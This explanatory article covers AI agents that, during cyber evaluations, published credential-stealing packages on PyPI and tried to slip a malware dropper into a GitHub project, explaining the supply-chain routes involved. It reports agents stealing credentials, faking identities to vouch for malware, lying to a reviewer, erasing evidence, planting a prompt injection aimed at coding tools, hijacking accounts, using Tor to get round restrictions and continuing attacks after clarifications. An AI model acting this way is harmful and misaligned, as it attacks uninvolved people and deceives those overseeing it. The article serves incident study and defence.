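# AI Agents That Publish Malicious Code on Public Platforms

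## How can code posted by one agent end up running on other people's machines?

An AI agent is an AI model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. With an internet connection, it can do much of what a programmer does online, including opening accounts and publishing software. In 2026, agents working on cybersecurity tests and other tasks published malicious packages on PyPI and RubyGems, two public collections of shared code, and one agent tried to get malware accepted into a software project on GitHub. Security engineers call this a supply-chain attack. It reaches victims through software they install or build on, so the attacker doesn't have to break into their machines directly.

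### Registries, dependencies and code that runs on installation

Programmers usually build much of a program from packages, which are bundles of reusable code. They get these from a package registry, such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript or RubyGems for Ruby. One short command containing the package's name downloads and installs it. Publishing a package is nearly as easy. Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can register a package on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

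Most packages need other packages, called dependencies, in order to work. The install command fetches these too, along with their own dependencies. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, which found that anyone installing an average npm package implicitly trusts 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. A downstream user (any person, company or machine that installs published code, directly or through other software) may therefore be running a package without having heard of it.

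Installing a Python package can also run code written by its author. A source distribution can contain a setup script, which the user's machine executes to build the package, and the author can put any instructions into that script. A built distribution, or wheel, is a renamed zip file that the installer only unpacks. Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* points out that unpacking a wheel runs none of its code, but that a single source-only package anywhere among the dependencies is enough for a setup script to run. The standard Python installer, pip, accepts both forms unless the user forbids one, and its manual page *Secure installs* warns that a default installation "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". That code runs with the permissions of the user who started the installation, so it can usually read the passwords and access keys stored on the same machine.

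JavaScript used to be at least as permissive. According to Semgrep's *RIP post/preinstall scripts* (2026), before June 2026 every installation handed control of the machine to every package in the dependency tree. Version 12 of npm, released in July, changed the default so that a dependency's install scripts run only if the user has explicitly allowed them, as described in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) by GitHub, which runs npm. Daily Security Review's *npm v12 Disables Auto-Run Scripts to Cut Supply Chain Risk* reports that two active malware campaigns had been relying on install scripts when the change was announced. The change reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a package's code can also run when a program first loads it, and packages are installed to be loaded.

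### Three routes to a stranger's machine

Suppose a fictional haulage firm, Brackwater Freight, has a setup guide that tells new programmers to install a package named brackwater-tools from PyPI. The package doesn't exist, perhaps because someone planned it but never published it. Whoever registers that name first can decide what runs on the laptop of every new programmer who follows the guide. The victims type the install command themselves, so the attacker doesn't have to send anyone a message or guess a password.

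Gaps like Brackwater's are common in real documentation. *npx Confusion* describes how Eriksen, who works at the security company Aikido, followed a project's official instructions in July 2025 and got an error because the package they named had never been registered. Eriksen then searched for other unclaimed npm package names that appeared in documentation or scripts. Aikido registered 128 of them, 14 in July 2025 and the rest the following January, and counted 121,539 downloads over the seven months. Three names accounted for 79 per cent of these. Security scanners and mirrors automatically download each new version of any npm package 60 to 100 times. If each package had only one version, that would explain only about 8,000 to 13,000 of the downloads, so most probably came from people or automated build systems following the instructions, though one build system can download the same package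 many times.

Downloading a package doesn't prove that its code ran, but Lupin & Holmes' *npx Used Confusion and It's Super Effective* (2026) documents a case in which it did. The researchers found a company's project file that called a nonexistent package through npx, a command that fetches a package and runs it. They registered the name and showed that their code then ran remotely. The company closed their report as merely informative, convinced that nobody would fall for it. None of the changes GitHub lists for npm 12 obviously helps here, since an npx user has asked for the package's program to run.

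The missing name can also come from a language model, since these models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Churilov found 104 such names that all five tested models had invented. Attackers seem to exploit few invented names, as only about 1 per cent were registered within six months. Still, at least 23 of the names the models suggested had at some point hosted malware, which the registries later removed.

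Malicious code can also reach users through a change to an existing project. Most open-source projects on GitHub accept contributions from strangers as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a human maintainer accepts or refuses. If the maintainer merges a malicious one, it goes out under the project's name to users who have trusted that name for years. The attacker has to get the change past the maintainer, so deceiving them well matters as much as writing good code.

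Human review gives less protection than it appears to, according to Bagmar and Saraf. They say that projects often merge documentation-only changes automatically, and that build systems may install anything listed in the changed files before a person has looked at them, though they didn't measure either effect separately. Their example is Ultralytics, a Python project with 8.9 million downloads a month. Someone opened a pull request titled "docs: readme" and used it to ship releases containing a cryptocurrency miner through the project's own automated GitHub workflow.

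An attacker who takes over a widely used package doesn't need to invent a plausible name or persuade a maintainer. The attacker steals a maintainer's password or publishing token and posts a new version, which users receive when they next install or update. Checking the package's name doesn't protect them, because the package and the account are both genuine. Miasma, one of the two campaigns that exploited npm's install scripts, was a worm that stole credentials. An attacker can use a stolen publishing credential to take over another package, so one theft can lead to a chain of them.

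Another AI agent, rather than a person, may install the code. Bagmar and Saraf tested this by planting traps in ordinary-looking Python projects and asking coding agents to set the projects up, without mentioning security. The agents reliably corrected crude misspellings of well-known packages but were far worse at noticing that a package came from an untrusted registry. The result also depended heavily on the software wrapped around the model. In one test, the same model caught the trap in 10 of 10 runs with one version of that software and in only 9 of 30 with another, though the second did better when the trap was slightly different. A developer following Brackwater's guide by hand might pause at an unfamiliar name, but an agent told to set up the project often installs the package before questioning it.

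### Exploit code and malware

Security researchers often publish dangerous code, mostly to good effect. For example, a researcher may post an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a particular flaw, so that others can test whether their own systems have the flaw. An exploit in a GitHub repository does nothing until someone downloads it, reads enough to operate it and points it at a target. A malicious package doesn't need anyone to point it at a target, because the victim triggers it by doing something routine.

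In 2021, in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, GitHub proposed separating "actively harmful content", which it bans, from "at-rest code" that supports security research, which it welcomes. Its current policy, *Active Malware or Exploits*, lets people post exploits and even malware for study, but forbids them to use the platform to deliver malicious programs in support of an attack. The same policy treats npm differently, as a place for installing and running code and "not for research". PyPI's *Acceptable Use Policy* goes further and explicitly bars research exploits, including those written for bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws.

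The same code can be allowed on one platform and banned on another. I think the registries are right to ban it, because code published on PyPI rarely stays unexecuted.

A researcher who uploads a harmless-looking demonstration under the name brackwater-tools cannot restrict it to people who only want to study it.

### Why anyone asks an agent to attack something

Before a new model's release, developers and governments want to know how much it could help a criminal. A cyber evaluation tests how well a model can carry out hacking tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs these tests, as do AI companies like Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

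The most common cybersecurity evaluation format is the capture-the-flag task, borrowed from competitions for human hackers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. The task doesn't prescribe a method. Grading is simple because the model either produces the flag or doesn't, but *AgentCyberRange* (2026) argues that flags don't capture what a realistic intrusion involves.

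Evaluators have therefore moved towards cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for hacking exercises. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute moved from adapted public puzzles to custom networks with varied operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools. One AISI range imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to do this. In April 2026, an Anthropic model became the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

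A good range is full of plausible company names, staff documents and setup guides, so a realistic appearance gives an agent little evidence that a target is real. Brackwater's guide would fit into a range. Its author might have included the missing package as a deliberate clue, or might have written a convincing document without checking the name against PyPI.

Evaluators also remove some of the protections that ordinary users encounter. Companies normally release their models with cyber classifiers, which are filters that block inputs or outputs that look like prohibited hacking. If a model scored low with these filters on, evaluators couldn't tell whether it lacked the skill or the filters had stopped it from showing the skill. Anthropic says that running without these safeguards is standard for cyber evaluations, but that the test environment must contain the model properly. The models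 in Anthropic's incidents still had their safety training.

Internet access is more contentious. Many evaluations run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no outside connection. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in the tests described in its *Incident Report* (2026), partly so that agents could download tools and partly because a capable human attacker would also have it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found this decision the most surprising part of the incident, but considered attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given open access and disabled classifiers. AISI concedes that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as the models improved.

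### Permission to attack does not choose the victims

Every hacking exercise has a scope, meaning the systems and actions it permits. Human testers usually agree on it in writing before they start. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents identified which systems were in scope, and AISI hadn't specifically told its agents to keep their attacks off the open internet. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar (2026) cautions companies that run agents against their own systems: "Authorising a model to attack a target does not bound where it goes."

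Publishing a package makes the problem worse than McKerchar's sentence suggests. An agent that breaks into a server has at least chosen that server, and a clear list of permitted targets might have stopped it, but an agent that publishes a package doesn't choose who installs it. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent full permission to attack Brackwater Freight, a fictional company, and the agent uploads a malicious package called brackwater-tools to the real PyPI. The package is then available to everyone, including a security company's scanner that installs new uploads to inspect them, a mirror that copies the registry, a programmer at a real business with a similar name, and a coding agent that has misread a requirements file. If the fictional company's simulated laptops never install anything from PyPI, the attack can only reach strangers.

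An agent's code can run on the machines of people the agent doesn't know exist. After a Claude model posted a package to PyPI, a company's scanner ran it. Anthropic writes that the model had never heard of the company, and that the code "impacted any system that ran it". Stopping the agent doesn't remove the package, which stays available until its publisher or the registry takes it down. Removing the package doesn't help machines that have already run the code.

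## What happened when Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI?

Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model attempting a capture-the-flag task, created the package that a security company's scanner ran. Anthropic first described the case on 30 July 2026, six days after finding it. In September, it published a transcript of the session and a much longer assessment that corrects the July account on several points. Anthropic doesn't give the upload date in either report. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026), Anthropic has said only that the earliest of the incidents it announced in July happened in April.

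### An exercise with an open connection

Irregular, a company that builds hacking exercises for AI developers, had designed the task around a fictional company. In the prompt, Anthropic described the environment as a simulation and told the model it had no internet access. The model recognised that the exercise was simulated and started work.

The part about the internet was wrong, because machines inside the exercise had live internet access. Anthropic says neither company knew this until Anthropic's staff discovered it in July. The exercise ran on separate infrastructure that couldn't reach Anthropic's internal systems or customer data, but this separation didn't protect anyone else on the internet.

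Anthropic calls the cause a misconfiguration in some places and a misunderstanding with Irregular in others. These could be different mistakes. A misconfiguration suggests that somebody set up a machine incorrectly, whereas a misunderstanding could mean that Irregular built an exercise with some internet access while Anthropic wrote a prompt for one without it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* fits either explanation. In it, Irregular says that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but also that controlled access is sometimes critical to a realistic test, and it promises to agree each exercise's setup with customers more clearly in future.

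If some people involved knew about the connection, they could easily have added an accurate sentence about it to the prompt. Anthropic thinks the model might have treated real systems differently if the prompt had been accurate.

### From a setup guide to a live package

Anthropic numbers the actions in the session from 0 to 1,881. In each action the model used a tool, usually after writing out some reasoning. No human replied to it between actions.

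By about action 30, the model had reached the real internet. About 30 actions later, it worked out that its own machine and the fictional company's machines might share a connection to the internet, or to a copy of it. In that case, anything it posted on a public site could reach the people it was supposed to attack.

The model had also found setup instructions for the fictional company's new developers. One step was to install a Python package from PyPI that nobody had registered, like the brackwater-tools package in the earlier example. According to the instructions, one of the simulated employees would install this package periodically. Between actions 60 and 69, the model decided to register the name itself, publish credential-stealing code under it, and wait for the employee to install it.

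Anthropic isn't sure whether Irregular intended this as the solution, but thinks it's plausible. If Irregular did, the exercise presumably needed a simulated PyPI, because a player who followed the intended route on the real site would be publishing malware publicly.

The model noticed this problem before it had opened an account. At action 81 it wrote that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then concluded that it was probably in a simulation.

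To publish on PyPI, the model needed an account, which required an email address. The email providers it tried required a phone number, and phone numbers cost money. It spent roughly actions 85 to 300 on email providers and actions 300 to 560 looking for a phone number, including a brief attempt to raise funds. It tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. On what it believed was a simulated checkout page for the payment company Stripe, it entered a dummy card number that programmers use in tests. None of this got it a phone number. It eventually went back to looking for an email provider, found a free one that PyPI accepted, and registered.

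Claude Mythos 5 published the package between about actions 1,395 and 1,450. The first upload came more than 1,300 actions after the decision, a gap of about 70 per cent of the whole session. Anthropic says that a human participant would probably have realised during that time that this was no longer just an exercise. The registration requirements were designed to stop ordinary spam and abuse, yet they delayed a capable agent for most of its session, though they did not prevent the upload.

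In July, Anthropic reported that the model had published a single malicious package, and in September it reported three versions of one. The accounts are compatible, since a package can have many versions, but Anthropic doesn't say which version each affected machine ran.

Fifteen outside machines installed the package and ran its code. Starting around action 1,456, the model went through stolen credentials, and over the next hundred actions it used some of them to enter a real security vendor's live database. Neither of Anthropic's reports describes what the database held. As far as Anthropic reports, the fictional employee the model wrote the package for never installed it.

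At about action 1,685, the model began work on a second malicious package, which it was still preparing when the session timed out. PyPI had probably removed the first package before the second attempt began. Anthropic says the runs involved in its incidents each took between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, so an average action in this session lasted at least 19 seconds. At that pace, more than an hour passed between the end of the first round of publishing and the start of the second attempt, and the first package was online for less than an hour. If that estimate is right, the removal protected later users of PyPI but did not stop the model from trying again.

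### Why a malware scanner lost its credentials

In July, Anthropic reported that the code had run on 15 real systems and identified only one of them as a security company's scanner. In September it said it believed that all 15 belonged to security vendors, who deliberately install new packages to inspect them, but it hasn't named the vendors. If that is correct, no ordinary programmer ran the code, so the count of 15 is a poor guide to how far a package would spread if it stayed up longer.

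Companies that look for malware can scan a package's code without running it, but malware authors disguise their code, and some have the harmful part download after installation. Many scanners therefore install a suspicious package on purpose, let any attack run, and record what the package does, including the files it opens and the servers it contacts. Security engineers call this detonation.

Detonation is reasonably safe when the machine contains nothing worth stealing. In *Anthropic Incident*, Sharma (2026) describes how the security company StepSecurity does it. The company runs each package in a new sandbox and destroys the sandbox afterwards. The sandbox holds no customer data and no passwords that work anywhere else, and a monitor records every outgoing connection. StepSecurity sells products that do some of this for other companies, so Sharma has a commercial reason to recommend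 the approach, but the reasoning behind it doesn't depend on those products.

The affected vendor's scanner held working credentials. When it installed the package, the model's code sent those credentials to a collection point the model had set up. They gave access to the vendor's live database.

In July, Anthropic said the vendor's scanner had treated packages from PyPI as safe to install, which would be an odd assumption for a malware scanner. According to the September description, the vendors install packages inside sandboxes because the packages might be dangerous. That suggests a more ordinary mistake. The vendor may have isolated the suspicious program from its other machines but left a database password inside the sandbox. Anthropic hasn't published enough about the vendor's system to confirm either explanation.

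The package also ran on the other 14 machines, but Anthropic does not report that the model stole usable credentials from any of them. This is some evidence that the vendor's loss came from its own setup rather than from a skilled attack. Anthropic says its models relied on basic techniques and exploited no complex vulnerabilities in the incidents it announced in July.

Sharma writes that the package was roughly an hour old when the 15 systems installed it, but it could have been at most about an hour old. The model was already working through stolen credentials within a few actions of the publishing stage, so at least one scanner must have installed the package very soon after it appeared. Scanners that watch for new uploads are likely to be the first machines to run any malicious package, so they need to withstand code that nobody has examined yet.

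The vendor's name remains private. StepSecurity fits Anthropic's description well enough that several people asked whether it was the victim. Sharma says the company asked Anthropic, which confirmed in writing that StepSecurity was not among the affected organisations.

### Who noticed, and when

PyPI reacted first, and Anthropic says the registry's own security systems removed the package automatically. The package was online for less than an hour, according to Anthropic's corrected figure. The July report had put it at roughly an hour, and the first version of the September assessment at about 90 minutes, which Anthropic corrected the next day.

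A person may also have been involved in the package's removal. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026), a journalist's newsletter, follows up a news story Hakan wrote about the case the day before. The story's web link contains the German for "how a Viennese stopped AI spy software from Anthropic", whereas Anthropic credits an automatic process. Both accounts could be true if somebody reported the package and PyPI's software then took it down.

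Hakan also names the package as mlflow-ui. The name came from someone called Boyd, who posted it in an online group that searches the web for traces of unsupervised AI agents, and Hakan says Boyd was right. Anthropic doesn't name the package in either of its reports, so the match should count as unproven for now. If the match is correct, it matters because MLflow is a popular tool for managing machine-learning experiments, and a programmer who wanted its user interface could plausibly have typed that name into an install command.

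The takedown didn't alert Anthropic. The company looked for incidents only after OpenAI, a competitor, disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began reviewing its old transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found the PyPI upload and two other incidents. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July, and it gave PyPI's team technical details that could help trace the activity.

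For that review, Anthropic used AI agents to quickly search 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have had internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found more runs with internet access that the search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many from work unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and a Claude model read those more closely. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but a Claude model was judging the conduct of other Claude models, and Anthropic's previous search had also looked complete when the company published it. METR's investigation should be a better check. The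 agreement runs for eight weeks at first and gives METR access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

The other three incidents were break-ins that didn't involve publishing a package. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's, and in one of those runs it downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into a stranger's system after its own target had shut down, and stopped when it recognised a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outsider's machine after accidentally making its own target unreachable and failing to abort the task.

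The victims don't seem to have noticed either. In July, Anthropic said that the two organisations it had reached hadn't detected the activity. Elsewhere in the same report, it says that none of the affected organisations had, although it was still trying to contact the third and couldn't have known whether that one had. Anthropic doesn't say whether the security vendor was one of the two it reached. If it was, a company whose business is finding malicious packages ran one, lost a database password to it, and learned of this from Anthropic.

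Irregular says nobody spotted the incidents as they happened because a hacking exercise fills the logs with attacks, so software that looks for attacks will flag almost everything. The company also says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. This explanation fits the Opus 4.7 case, where an attack on a real website would have looked much like an attack on a simulated one.

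It is less convincing for the PyPI case. The agent spent hundreds of actions trying to obtain email accounts, phone numbers and money, which players of these exercises don't normally do, and Anthropic itself considers a search for cryptocurrency unlikely to be part of one. The exercise was also supposed to have no internet connection, so any successful contact with a public website should have raised an alarm without anyone having to judge the model's behaviour. Anthropic accepts that testing the connections beforehand, or watching the logs during the run, would have helped expose the fault sooner.

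### Two revised explanations

Irregular published its account in mid-August, after the AI companies had made their own disclosures. It focuses on the company whose name matched a fictional target and doesn't discuss the PyPI upload. Irregular had checked the name and believed nobody was using it, but missed a little-known website. That oversight explains why Opus 4.7 attacked that company, but it can't explain the upload, which began with a missing package and affected vendors that no document in the exercise had mentioned.

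Irregular nevertheless describes all the public disclosures as the same underlying issue, originating in "a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic says that each of the three incidents it announced in July came from a different fictional scenario. The exercises may well have shared a faulty network setup, and if so, Irregular is right about a common cause. But The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objects that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Woodward seems right. Fixing the network would have prevented both the upload and the break-ins, but a company that checks only for clashing names would miss the next unregistered package.

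The Record also points out that Irregular didn't say how many incidents there were in total. By then, OpenAI and Meta had each said that one of its models reached the internet during Irregular's tests and attacked an outside party. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* attributes the attack on the similarly named company to Mythos, but Anthropic attributes it to Opus 4.7 and links Mythos 5 only to the package.

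Anthropic's explanation has changed more than Irregular's. In July it judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and said the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It considered Opus 4.7's break-in the most serious in impact, because that model had reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. By September it was most concerned about Mythos 5. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed, and it described the behaviour behind the upload as reckless. Anthropic still thinks a properly isolated environment would have prevented all four incidents, but it no longer thinks the open connection is enough to explain what Mythos 5 did.

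## What happened when an agent tried to get malware into a GitHub project?

On 28 July 2026, two days before Anthropic published its first account of the PyPI upload, the UK's AISI discovered that Claude Mythos 5 had attacked strangers in one of AISI's own tests as well. The agent had hidden malware in a pull request to a public GitHub project and invented people to vouch for it. AISI described the case on 4 August in a blog post and a longer technical report.

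AISI had been comparing a new cyber range with an older one. Gooding writes in *UK Cyber Test* that both were versions of an exercise called "Doing Life". Over four days, AISI ran seven models on the two ranges a total of 122 times. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. Each agent worked without human help on a virtual machine equipped with hacking tools. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

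In 10 of the runs, an agent targeted real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, but most came from one agent's sustained effort. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against using these counts to compare the two models, because AISI hasn't established that they ran under the same conditions.

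### A stranger mistaken for part of the exercise

In the most serious run, which lasted 34.5 hours, a Mythos 5 agent searched the public internet for words connected with the range's fictional setting and found a GitHub repository whose name matched one of them. Through the repository, the agent found a second developer, whose email domain also appeared in the range's DNS cache, a record of internet addresses that machines have recently looked up.

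The agent treated the second match as a sign that the developer was part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up study, shows that this was weak evidence, because the domain belonged to the developer's email provider and the cache contained lookups of many common services. Anyone with an account at the same provider would have matched just as well.

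Neither developer had any connection to AISI, but the agent decided that a machine inside the range would automatically install updates to the second developer's software. It planned to get its own code into that software, wait for the update and take control of the machine. Nothing in the range used the software, so a successful attack would have reached only outsiders.

### A bug fix with malware inside

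Reuters (2026) later identified the project as myNetwork, a network scanning program. The agent researched both developers and used their past activity to estimate when its target would be online. It then opened a pull request under the name miraholt31.

The pull request contained a working fix for a bug, so a maintainer who tested only the fix would have found nothing wrong. It also contained a dropper, a small program that downloads further malware. The agent had written the dropper to stay inactive during the project's automated tests.

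If the maintainer had merged the change, it would have compromised anyone developing the program and, once the project built its next release, anyone who downloaded the installer. That may not have been many people. When Järviniemi and colleagues later questioned Mythos 5 about the maintainer, it mentioned release files with only two or three downloads each. But the agent had picked the project because of two coincidences, which could also have led it to a popular one.

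In addition to the pull request, the agent emailed both developers under false names and sent five file transfers. Two contained malware, and the other three urged the maintainer to merge and release the change. AISI couldn't establish whether anyone opened any of the transfers. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent aimed to use the transfers to steal GitHub credentials and merge the change itself.

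The agent also posted a bug report on myPhotos, another of the maintainer's projects, with instructions hidden in the text. A person looking at the page wouldn't see them, but an AI coding tool reading the report would. The instructions told three such tools by name, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, to download and run a script. Security researchers call this a prompt injection. The maintainer used Claude Code, so if it had followed the instructions, it could have infected the maintainer's machine before the maintainer had agreed to anything.

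### The student who objected

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships that summer. He was looking for GitHub projects to help with, partly to improve his CV, when he came across the pull request. He wrote on the project's page that the request contained "a hidden malware dropper".

The agent denied it. It then used a second account, in the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, to say that she used myNetwork, had reviewed the code and had found nothing wrong. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's report, quoted by Willison, the agent planned to delay this comment by a few minutes so that "it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent then used the first account to publicly thank the second for its "independent verification".

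During the argument, the agent used three versions of the malware, replacing each after someone pointed it out. It edited its earlier posts and rewrote the pull request's history to remove the evidence. It had first denied that there was any malicious code, but now said that some had been left over by accident from private testing. According to AISI, it also considered continuing under a new identity.

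The deception nearly worked on Demir, who told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated container and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about it, and both checks supported his suspicion. Another Claude model had written the malware. The maintainer agreed with Demir and closed the pull request "for security reasons".

Demir's test briefly let the agent run commands inside his container, but the agent retrieved no credentials there and didn't get out. He fared better than the security vendor whose scanner ran the PyPI package.

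AISI's blog post mostly credits the maintainer with catching the malware. In Reuters' account, Demir played the larger part, since he raised the alarm and then defended his warning when two apparent users disagreed. Nobody knows whether the maintainer would have noticed the dropper without him, and Reuters couldn't reach the maintainer.

AISI learned of the attack from its own security team, not from this public argument. On the morning of 28 July, the team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and later reviewed all 212,840 messages from the 122 runs. It also paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had added new controls (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*,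 2026).

It was also lucky that the alarm went off. The use of Tor set it off, and the same lies sent over an ordinary connection would not have. AISI had no system for monitoring the agents in real time.

Demir learned that he had been arguing with an AI only when AISI contacted him. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters. Reuters checked his story against archived GitHub messages and emails written at the time, which makes it hard to believe that the incident was a publicity stunt. Some commentators wondered whether the AI incidents disclosed that summer were stunts, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

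### What the need for consent changes

Once Mythos 5 had a PyPI account, it could publish there without anyone's approval. On GitHub it needed a maintainer's approval, which gave Demir time to read the code and object before it could reach downstream users.

Piergiorgio Ladisa, a researcher in software supply-chain security, told Reuters that human hackers had tried to trick an open-source maintainer into accepting malicious code at least once before, and that autonomous agents could greatly increase the scale of such attempts. Maintainers often judge a stranger's contribution by the contributor's history and by what other users say about it, and Gooding points out that an agent can fake both. The agent in this case had more trouble hiding what the code did, because anyone suspicious could run it in a container and watch. Review protects users when somebody does that, but an unpaid maintainer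 may not bother if the bug fix looks plausible and a user says it works.

Dependabot, a GitHub service that automatically checks which packages a project depends on, also runs without a maintainer's approval. In a different run, Mythos 5 placed a malicious Python setup script in repositories that Dependabot processed, and the script ran in at least 53 containers operated by GitHub. AISI found no sign that the script escaped the containers or compromised GitHub's underlying systems.

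This case helps explain how two seemingly conflicting statements could both be true. AISI says it has found no evidence of real-world harm, while Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took actions in nine of its 43 runs that "impacted real people and organizations". Code that ran in 53 of GitHub's containers affected GitHub, even if it broke nothing. GitHub, Demir and the maintainer also spent time dealing with the agents.

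### Agents that used each other's accounts

AISI ran each agent on its own virtual machine, and the agents were supposed to work independently. The agent that reached Dependabot had also left a working GitHub credential in a public file. Agents in other runs found it and took control of the account.

The agents also found each other's notes in a shared GitHub repository, where they left instructions for whoever came next. One agent publicly offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge. In the myNetwork run, the agent left a fake bot message saying that its pull request had been approved and was waiting to be merged. The message was meant for an AI agent to read, so the agent was prepared to deceive other agents as well as people.

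GitHub eventually suspended the shared account. Mythos 5 appealed against the suspension while posing as a human.

The agents ran on separate machines, and nobody had designed a channel between the runs, but the agents were no longer isolated once they could all write to the same public website. Stopping one agent may therefore not end its influence, because a later one can use its accounts and plans. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

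The sharing also makes the count of 10 affected runs harder to interpret. An agent that finds a working account and instructions for using it can misbehave more easily than one that starts without them, so the 10 runs weren't independent tests of what the models would do.

### AISI's explanation

AISI says the agents were trying to complete their task, and that nobody had told them to deceive anyone. According to SC Media, AISI had mistakenly given some agents on the newer, harder range the prompt written for the older one. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, this prompt prohibited attacking the machine that agents were supposed to break into first. An agent that believed the prompt would have concluded that no permitted solution existed.

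The agent could have stopped and reported the problem. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more creative and transgressive solutions, but it doesn't think the faulty prompt fully explains what happened. In some runs, agents with all the instructions they needed also went beyond the exercise.

The prompts didn't say which uses of the internet were forbidden or tell the agents not to manipulate people. AISI explains that such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers and users intend. Most human testers wouldn't need to be told not to send malware to a stranger, but the instruction would have been easy to add.

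In its August account, AISI cautioned that it had seen a small number of events under unusual conditions, with a configuration that ordinary customers can't buy. It had no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. It also couldn't say when the agent understood that its actions were real. The agent's written reasoning referred to the real world at some points and to a test at others.

### Replaying the attack

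In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of the transcripts. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI's researchers tried to find out whether better information would have stopped the agent.

Järviniemi and colleagues started from the moment just before the agent submitted its malicious change. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their work into a summary, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This agent's summary had described the two developers as "personas". The researchers changed this to "people" and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the accounts were older than the exercise and that nothing in the range used the software. They then let Mythos 5 continue from the edited summary. Another AI model simulated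 the responses of GitHub and the range, so nothing Mythos 5 did could reach a real person.

With about four of the clarifications in place, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing for an attack as continuing it, so Mythos 5 didn't necessarily deliver malware in every run.

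Next they added a section to the summary saying that the developers were real and must not be attacked. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs, down from 25 of 25. This is worrying because the instruction was so clear, but it is also a large improvement. A similar sentence in the original prompt might well have prevented the attack on myNetwork, though AISI couldn't have relied on it.

The maintainer in these replays really was simulated, so a model that noticed this would have had less reason to stop. The researchers checked Mythos 5's written reasoning and found that, in just 9 per cent of the replays, the model considered whether its tool results were simulated. However, written reasoning may leave out things that influence the model's behaviour.

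The researchers also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real. In 90 per cent of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's repository as evidence that the target was simulated, though human programmers who use Claude Code often keep such a file. Some answers argued that a legitimate exercise would never involve attacking an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. That argument holds only if the exercise called for the attack.

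Most of the other models tested also continued the attack in at least some replays, but Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the tests. AISI's researchers say they can't confidently separate the two explanations. They are sharing the transcripts with METR, the independent evaluator also examining Anthropic's incidents, so that it can reach its own conclusions.

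## What did OpenAI's agents publish on RubyGems and Hugging Face?

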